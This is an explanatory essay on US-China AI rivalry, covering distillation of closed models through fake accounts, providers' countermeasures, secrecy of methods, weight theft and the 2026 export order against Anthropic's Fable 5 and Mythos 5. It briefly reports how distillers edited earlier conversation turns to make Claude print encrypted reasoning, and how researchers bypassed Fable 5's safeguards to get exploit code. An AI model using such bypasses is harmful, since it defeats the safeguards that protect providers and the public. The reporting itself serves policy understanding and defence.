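The simplest defence is to refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But resellers outside China offer access to American models through networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

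Anthropic has responded with stricter identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which resellers most often abused. It also uses software that looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts. Tens of thousands of similar requests to analyse data from hundreds of accounts are suspicious, even though a single such request would not be. Detection can come late because a pattern takes time to form. Amodei acknowledged that companies can often identify the accounts only after much of the distillation has happened, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

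Providers can also make their models' output less useful for training. Claude works through a problem before it answers, and a record of this reasoning is more valuable to someone copying the model than the answer alone. Anthropic encrypts the record before sending it to developers who use its API. Their programs send the encrypted record back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped.

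Distillers got around the encryption by changing earlier parts of a conversation, which could make Claude print the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks for such changes and, if it finds any, rejects the request or drops the reasoning. On several models the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because new accounts were responsible for most of the abuse. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, it applies to everyone. On most of the newest models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a banned distiller can no longer simply move its collected transcripts to a new account.

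In October Anthropic reported early results showing that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and the reasoning tokens they obtained by a factor of 10 to 100, according to EconoTimes. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and it can't count campaigns it has failed to detect. The remaining data could still be useful, since one per cent of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would be 288,000, more than 25 times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used.

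Measures against copying also inconvenience honest customers. Developers may have to rewrite the many programs that shorten or edit long conversations to save money. Anthropic says its detection software could also block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, which could still be a serious nuisance for a company that sends millions of requests.

No provider can solve the problem alone, because a distiller it shuts out can move to another provider, as Moonshot reportedly did. These defences also can't protect a model whose weights are public. A Chinese developer can download Meta's Muse Spark Open or OpenAI's gpt-oss and see every probability the model assigns, without an account. As long as such models are well behind the frontier, distilling them is less useful than distilling closed ones.

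### Sharing information between rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation in the spring of 2026. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. If Anthropic finds a network of false accounts, for example, it can tell the others which internet addresses and payment methods to look for. Chinese state media called the cooperation a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

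American antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies did it properly. A list of suspicious internet addresses fits that description fairly well.

The companies would take a greater legal risk if they exchanged prices or customer lists, or agreed to refuse a particular customer. Each company can reduce the risk by deciding for itself which accounts to close. Lawful cooperation is harder to distinguish from unlawful cooperation in cases of distillation than in ordinary hacking, because the suspected attackers are also competitors who charge less. City AM described the cooperation as an attempt to protect the American companies' commercial edge.

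### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice?

The accusers and the signatories of the July letter agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". Much of it is also mundane. According to Interconnects, developers who distill mostly use another company's model to process and refine existing data.

The clearest legal complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for such use of its own outputs. But a company in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce those terms against a laboratory in Hangzhou that used a reseller's accounts.

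It is harder to call this copying theft. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers. Trade secret law allows people to study a product to work out how it was made, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. The false accounts may therefore matter more in court than the training that followed.

Critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because Anthropic itself downloaded books from pirate libraries and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The comparison is a fair reason to feel less sympathy for Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether distillation helps the Chinese state.

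Anthropic warns that copying is a security risk because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and foreign laboratories could pass the abilities to military and intelligence agencies. A distilled model will not necessarily refuse the same requests as the original, since its developer can remove refusals from the training examples. But the developer can also add its own safeguards, so distillation does not have to produce an unsafe model.

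TechRadar's August article *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* provides some evidence for the military concern, listing OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools among those reportedly used. If the report is right, keeping weights private did not stop the Chinese military from benefiting from American models, although the military gained much less than it would have with the weights.

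### What the law could do

Distillation was not illegal in November 2026, as AsiaOne noted. Osmonbekov (2026) writes that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale either. Whether access to a model over the internet could count as an export is a separate legal question.

A law that banned training on another company's outputs without permission would apply to far more than the campaigns Anthropic describes. A university that used a closed model to label its data could break the law, and so could an American start-up that used one to check examples for its own open model. Developers could also train on a competitor's outputs without knowing it, because AI-generated text is now common on the web. Large companies could avoid much of this risk by distilling their own models, so a broad law would hurt small developers most.

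A narrower law could target people who use false identities or resellers to collect outputs in bulk after a provider has refused them access. That would cover the conduct described in Anthropic's reports without restricting ordinary data processing. Smaller developers would still have to obey the providers' terms, which they can read before signing up.

Enforcement is the main weakness of either approach. The government's plans in April were to share information, help companies develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the last of these "borderline funny" in hindsight. Anthropic said Alibaba's campaign began that same month.

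The United States has so far been reluctant to punish the companies. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department, wanting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, held off placing DeepSeek on its trade blacklist even though a committee of several agencies had judged the company a national security risk. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Alibaba is challenging that decision.

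The Entity List, the US trade blacklist, might not have much effect on distillation. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company in the summer of 2026. A company that already uses false accounts is unlikely to stop because it has lost the right to buy American goods.

Financial sanctions would hurt more, since they generally forbid Americans to do business with the target. But they could create legal trouble for American companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen. China has also threatened to retaliate. Congress could write a more precise penalty, but any bill it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

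## How much do published research and technical details help a rival?

A company that collects a closed model's answers learns what the model can do, but very little about how its developer trained it. Papers, published code and former employees can supply that knowledge. This knowledge is especially valuable to Chinese developers because it partly makes up for their shortage of chips. The leading American companies now publish much less about their methods than they used to, while many Chinese companies still publish a lot.

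### What a rival could learn

A model's design is the easiest part of it to pass on. For example, many large models today, including GLM-5.2, send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A good engineer can rebuild such a design from a detailed paper, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its design.

A training recipe sets out the stages of training and the settings for each. One important setting is how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 OpenAI paper favoured bigger models, but in 2022 DeepMind showed that this was a mistake. Its model with 70 billion parameters outperformed one four times as large that had used about the same compute, because the smaller model was trained on far more text. Other developers could correct the mistake as soon as they read DeepMind's paper.

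Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the approximate proportions of the model's training text: 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent other languages. A rival could copy these proportions quickly, but would still have to collect, filter and check trillions of tokens of text.

Companies seldom publish their failed experiments. DeepSeek's R1 paper is an exception, and describes two approaches the company abandoned, including a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. Such a list can save a rival months of work. Most of this knowledge stays with experienced staff, who can also tell why a training run has started to go wrong. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. Contracts can forbid engineers from taking documents to a new employer, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation*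 (2025) points out that they do not stop general expertise from moving with the person.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save. If a developer needed 60,000 chips for a month last year to train a model to a given level of ability, and needs 10,000 for a month this year, methods have improved sixfold.

That is also the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, and then described each model's ability C with the equation

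C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the number of calculations used in training, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing Meta's Llama models of the same generation, which used the same methods with different amounts of compute. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

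The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. The researchers don't know why the two differ so much.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. It also argues that much of the gain comes from better training data. If so, a rival would gain less than tenfold a year from published papers, because it would have to redo most of the work on data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year by tracking only the models that reached a known level of ability with the least compute so far. That method is closer to the situation of a company trying to catch up.

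Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that set new records. He credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His figures also show that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement therefore came from later training, where models learn by trial and error, and most public estimates do not fully capture the methods used at that stage.

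McCandlish said that compute remains an important basis for AI research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it has an interest in believing this, and outsiders cannot check it.

The pace may also have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much, so it is too early to replace the sixfold estimate with a much higher one.

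### A laboratory with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model today, and a rival has only a tenth of the compute. The rival can match that model once better methods have cut the compute needed to a tenth. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the wait in months is

12 × ln(10) / ln(g)

At sixfold a year, this comes to a wait of about 15 months. The other estimates range from about half a year to more than three years.

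| Yearly improvement in methods | Source of the estimate | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 40 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 15 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 |
| 16 times | Low end of MIRI's range | 10 |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's range | 7 |

The calculation assumes that the rival's compute doesn't grow, that methods keep improving at a steady rate, and that new methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. It also assumes the rival learns of each new method as soon as the leader does. If the rival learns of every method six months late, it needs 21 months instead of 15. Keeping methods secret therefore extends the leader's advantage by about as long as the secrets last.

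The leader also keeps improving during those 15 months. When someone else publishes a better method, the leader can use it too, with ten times as much compute. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 0.39 points of ability, however good the methods become. Better methods and more compute have together improved the best models by about 0.55 points a year. A rival that knows all the leader's methods and expands its compute equally fast would therefore stay about eight months behind.

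That is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. The tenfold gap is also realistic, based on Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute, although that spending also covered experiments and serving customers. The close match is partly luck, given how uncertain k is, and distillation also helps Chinese companies keep up. But the difference in compute alone could produce a lag of this size, even if American companies had no important secrets.

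Some published methods help the leader more than its rivals, because they save proportionally more compute in the larger training runs that the leader can afford. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. With 10¹⁵ calculations, the transformer needed about a sixth of the compute that the older design needed for the same result. With 30 times as many calculations, it needed only a twenty-sixth. However, the experiments were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to reach the size of real models.

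A company that invents a method still gives up its head start by publishing it. It benefits less directly, because other people improve the idea and researchers who want to publish are more willing to work there.

### What American companies still publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish long documents about what their strongest models can do and how they behave in safety tests. These usually leave out the model's size, design and data mixture, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing even the approximate compute behind Claude hurt Anthropic competitively, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret. Publishing a pretraining loss curve is a similar compromise, because it shows competitors how much a company's models have improved but not how the company improved them.

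Anthropic was more restrictive when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removals protect Anthropic's methods from American competitors as much as from Chinese ones, and they also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question of public safety.

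In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind said its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. Chinese models have been measured at roughly six months behind US ones, so a delay of that length could slow a rival that is trying to catch up.

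Nvidia is much more open. It has released the training data and recipes for its Nemotron models as well as the weights, which helps it sell chips to people who train their own models. Microsoft has published the weights of its small Phi models and papers explaining how it trained them on text written by other models. Meta's Muse Spark Open lets outsiders study the design of a large model. The work all three companies have published is on models below the frontier, which limits what a Chinese laboratory can learn from it.

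Secrecy also protects a method only for a time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid both the training method and the model's full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper that explained how to train a similar model. Other laboratories had a better idea of where to look simply because they knew o1 worked. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites this tendency in arguing against broad government control of research ideas, on the grounds that it would be hard to enforce and easy to abuse.

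### What American companies learn from Chinese papers

DeepSeek's papers are unusually detailed. Its December 2024 paper on the V3 model explained how the company saved compute by using less precise numbers during training, and how it kept its chips busy while they exchanged data. Another paper from that year described a way to train a model by trial and error that uses less compute. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Nvidia used this method for reasoning models it released in 2025.

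American and Chinese developers also build on each other's published work. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training. Moonshot adapted it for much larger models and reported that it needed only about half the compute of the standard method. The company then published its changes, so American developers could use the improved version.

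American companies gain a lot from the research that Chinese laboratories publish. They can read all of it, try the methods with more compute and keep their improvements to themselves. If Chinese companies became as secretive as OpenAI and Anthropic, American developers would lose a free source of tested methods.

### Theft of methods and weights

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the material included designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI. Prosecutors said that pasting text into a note-taking program and saving it as PDF files helped him avoid immediate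 detection.

Ding took engineering details, not weights. Those details show how to make thousands of chips work together, which a company could use for many future models, whereas stolen weights give the thief one model that gradually goes out of date. But a thief can use stolen weights immediately, while engineering documents are of little use without the chips and staff to apply them.

Weights are also easier to guard. A model with 816 billion parameters, such as Muse Spark Open, takes up about 800 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. A company can limit how much data leaves the machines that store a model's weights, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. Such limits would not stop an employee who had memorised which experiments failed. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology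 from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that companies probably neglect protecting such secrets even more than they neglect protecting weights.

The best-known guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It sets out five levels of security, according to the kind of attacker a company could probably stop:

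1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who try many targets and spend little effort on each.
3. Criminal groups and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' highest-priority operations.

A company worried about the Chinese state needs at least the fourth of RAND's security levels. RAND judged that no one could yet reach the fifth, and that doing so would probably require government help. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its policy covered criminals and most corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. A company below the fourth level can't rely on keeping a model closed to prevent the Chinese state from getting it.

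RAND also recommended giving fewer people access to the weights. This slows research, because engineers often need the weights to do their jobs, but it has the advantage of applying to everyone, whatever their nationality.

### Chinese researchers and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

American AI companies depend heavily on people from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at AI companies, and that many other researchers would also struggle to get a security clearance. US law can also restrict what employers may show foreign staff.

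Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, has been at the centre of this dispute for years. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, argued against the lab in a 2023 article in The Hill, *How American companies are fueling China's AI race*. He wrote that thousands of researchers trained there had gone on to major Chinese AI companies, and that Microsoft had worked with people from a Chinese military university on research that could be used for surveillance and censorship. Microsoft replied that it had published the research so that everyone could benefit.

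The laboratory's most famous paper illustrates both sides of the argument. In 2015 four of its researchers described ResNet, a design with shortcuts that let information skip layers. These shortcuts made very deep networks practical to train, and nearly every language model, including Claude and ChatGPT, now uses them. One of the four later worked for Facebook, and the other three joined or founded Chinese companies.

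Microsoft has kept the laboratory but restricted its research and hiring. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that researchers there could not work on facial recognition or quantum computing, and that Microsoft would not hire people from universities linked to the Chinese military. Microsoft had also planned to move some of its leading AI researchers from China to Vancouver. These limits address the most obvious military risks but do little about the general expertise that researchers take with them when they leave.

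Broad suspicion can make that problem worse by pushing researchers to leave, since one who moves to Beijing takes years of experience along without committing theft. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to find economic spies, but many of its cases were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, and several of those cases collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that many were afraid to do research in the United States and had considered leaving.

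A company's statements about China can drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said that he did so largely because of Anthropic's statements about China. The United States lost nothing by his move, since Google is also American. The same year, another researcher named Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. He is not known to have taken any documents, but Tencent gained someone who had seen how a leading American laboratory works.

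The Ding case justifies closer monitoring of people who can copy valuable files, and checks for undisclosed outside jobs, but not treating every Chinese colleague as a likely spy. The American lead depends partly on Chinese researchers, and a policy that pushed even a few of the best towards Chinese companies could give those companies more knowledge than it protected.

### The CIA's briefings on Chinese AI

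On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with leading American developers. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026) says that, according to a former official, the agency set up a new unit for the work. Officials also named Meta and Elon Musk's AI business as recipients. The Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the briefings were.

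Stan (2026) reports in *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that the CIA's briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies its spies are after. Information about the spies' targets is ordinary protection against theft, but information about China's progress could give companies a commercial advantage. For example, if the CIA told a laboratory that a Chinese rival had spent months on a method that didn't work, the laboratory could avoid the same mistake.

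American policy has long opposed spying for the benefit of particular companies. President Obama banned it in a 2014 order, and President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance said that collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage was not a legitimate aim. The CIA declined to tell the Post how the briefings fit with that order. An official said Congress knew about them.

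Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on 9 December that China was "gravely concerned". She accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. American officials have accused China of such theft for years, and the briefings make that complaint easier for Beijing to dismiss. They also give Chinese laboratories a reason to guard their work more closely. If DeepSeek and Moonshot published less as a result, American companies could lose more than they gain from the CIA.

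## When does US law treat sharing a model as an export?

Under US export law, an American company can usually publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including people in China, but may need a licence to send them privately to a Chinese company. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also applies when foreigners only use a model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though it did, and Anthropic had to take its two strongest models offline for everyone.

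### What the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exports of civilian products that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A chip's design and the instructions for making it both count as technology.

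Most exports need no licence. A company needs one if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put the item on its control list for that destination, if the recipient is on the Entity List, or if the company knows that the item is for a forbidden purpose such as Chinese military intelligence. BIS can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is-informed letter", which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

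Published material falls outside the EAR. Under section 734.7, software or technology counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by putting it in a library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. Research papers can qualify this way, as can weights that anyone may download and share. Weights might not qualify if the developer lets people download them but forbids them to pass on copies.

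Under section 734.13, exports include sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind, called a deemed export, is treated as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen on a US work visa is a foreign person under this rule, but one with a green card is not. The deemed export rule does not apply to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

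For years BIS told companies that using software remotely was not an export, because the customer never receives a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the bureau still had on its website in June. In a 2016 rule BIS added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

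In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of items covered by the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown's lawyers both see the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill was still pending at the end of June and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027.

### The short life of the Diffusion Rule

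The Biden administration tried to put model weights on the control list in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports, would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies based in close allied countries could have received these weights more easily. The rule exempted all published weights and closed models weaker than the best open model.

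The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of its requirements. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the change more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

Anthropic says that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some record-setting ones, with less compute than the threshold, so a rule based on compute alone would not have covered them. A lower threshold would have covered them, but also many weaker models whose developers used compute less efficiently.

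### Why publication can be freer than a private transfer

Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so OpenAI would need a licence to send it unpublished weights, and BIS would probably refuse. But OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Z.ai could download them like anyone else. If the rules are meant to keep American AI from Chinese companies, it seems backwards to require a licence for sending weights to one of those companies but not for publishing them to everyone.

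One defence of the rule is free speech, because American courts very rarely allow the government to require permission before publication. Another is that controlling public material would burden Americans without keeping it from foreign governments, which can already read it. Publication also gives American companies, universities and allies the same benefit as China, whereas a private transfer to Z.ai would help only Z.ai.

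The argument that foreigners can already get published material is strong for a textbook that has been in libraries for years but weak for new weights, because nobody outside the company has the weights until it publishes them. Unlike a paper, weights also work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips. Some legal scholars therefore think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

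The exemption for published material already has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its author meets certain conditions. Since 2020 BIS has also controlled the online posting of files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make the main parts of a gun. BIS could write a comparable exception for the weights of unusually dangerous models, though someone would certainly challenge it in court.

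Such an exception would matter mainly for an American model well ahead of anything Chinese developers had published.

### Four ways to share a model

Meta would need no export licence to post a new model's weights on a public website, even if the first person to download them worked for the Chinese army. It is less clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could stop Meta before it posted them. Because the weights would still be unpublished, BIS might be able to require a licence by sending Meta an "is-informed" letter. But Meta would argue that the government was censoring it in advance, and no court has decided such a case for an AI model.

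If an American company instead sends unpublished weights to its own office in Beijing, that is plainly an export, but it would probably not need a licence. The control list has had no entry for model weights since the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, and an ordinary commercial office is not a forbidden recipient. The company would need a licence to send the weights to an organisation on the Entity List, or if it knew that they would end up with Chinese military intelligence. The fear of losing the weights to a competitor deters most companies more than the law does.

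If a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a laboratory in California and a colleague shows her its unpublished training code, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. The company needs a licence only if sending the code to China would require one. Ordinary training code does not need a licence, but details of how to design an advanced chip might. If BIS put model weights back on the control list, the company could need a licence before she worked with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mostly affect employees like her, since ordinary users never receive the weights. The control could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to make its models safer.

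In the last case, a user in Shanghai sends a question through an API and gets an answer. Under BIS's older view, the company has not exported the model, which stays on its server. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers under their own policies. The answer itself might still count as controlled technology if it explained how to build chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for China. Rozenshtein thinks this reading of the rules is arguable. A provider would find it very hard to apply this reading to millions of answers a day.

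### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

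Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials learned of the findings and contacted the company.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent his letter on 12 June, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 that afternoon. Some early accounts wrongly said there was no written order, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. However, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company lacked written evidence of the problem.

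Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees at its offices in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

He gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

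Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours. Its older models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that UK AISI lost access while testing the new models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned other businesses that they might also have to find out which of their foreign staff used such models indirectly, through office software or programming tools.

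Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day over the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The public still could not use Fable 5.

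Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, in its own tests, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on the release of future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

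### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said in the government's defense that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company had refused. He said that the weakness could give users a working cyber weapon, and that the government had issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

Officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards stop users of the public version from using those abilities. If Chinese intelligence officers found a general way around these safeguards, they could use an American model far better at hacking than China's own. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South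 Korean telecommunications company.

The public evidence suggests that this weakness was much less serious. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, the order did not deny China any ability described in the report, because a Chinese model already had those abilities. The results are Anthropic's own, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them.

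Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That weakens the claim that only an emergency order could protect the country. The government may have had classified evidence of a wider danger, but it lifted the order after 18 days, which suggests that the problem was fixable.

The order also followed months of hostility between the administration and Anthropic. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking capabilities. This does not prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, though published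 criteria would have made it easier to tell whether they did.

### Was the order lawful?

The order depended on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review calls that "a considerable stretch", because a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, design or source code.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release of technology just because distillation is possible. The comparison is most useful for foreign users inside the country. Sending object code abroad is an export, so for users overseas the better argument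 is that they receive no copy of the model.

Lutnick's legal basis for the order, Section 744.22, was also a poor fit. It concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order restricted Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese and Russians. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using the section to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

Two Republican and two Democratic members of the U.S. House of Representatives questioned the other ground in a 2026 letter. They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires it to do before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

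The government might have had a stronger case if it had controlled particular outputs, such as working code for attacking American networks. But Lutnick named the models themselves and identified no controlled product that their answers would help someone build.

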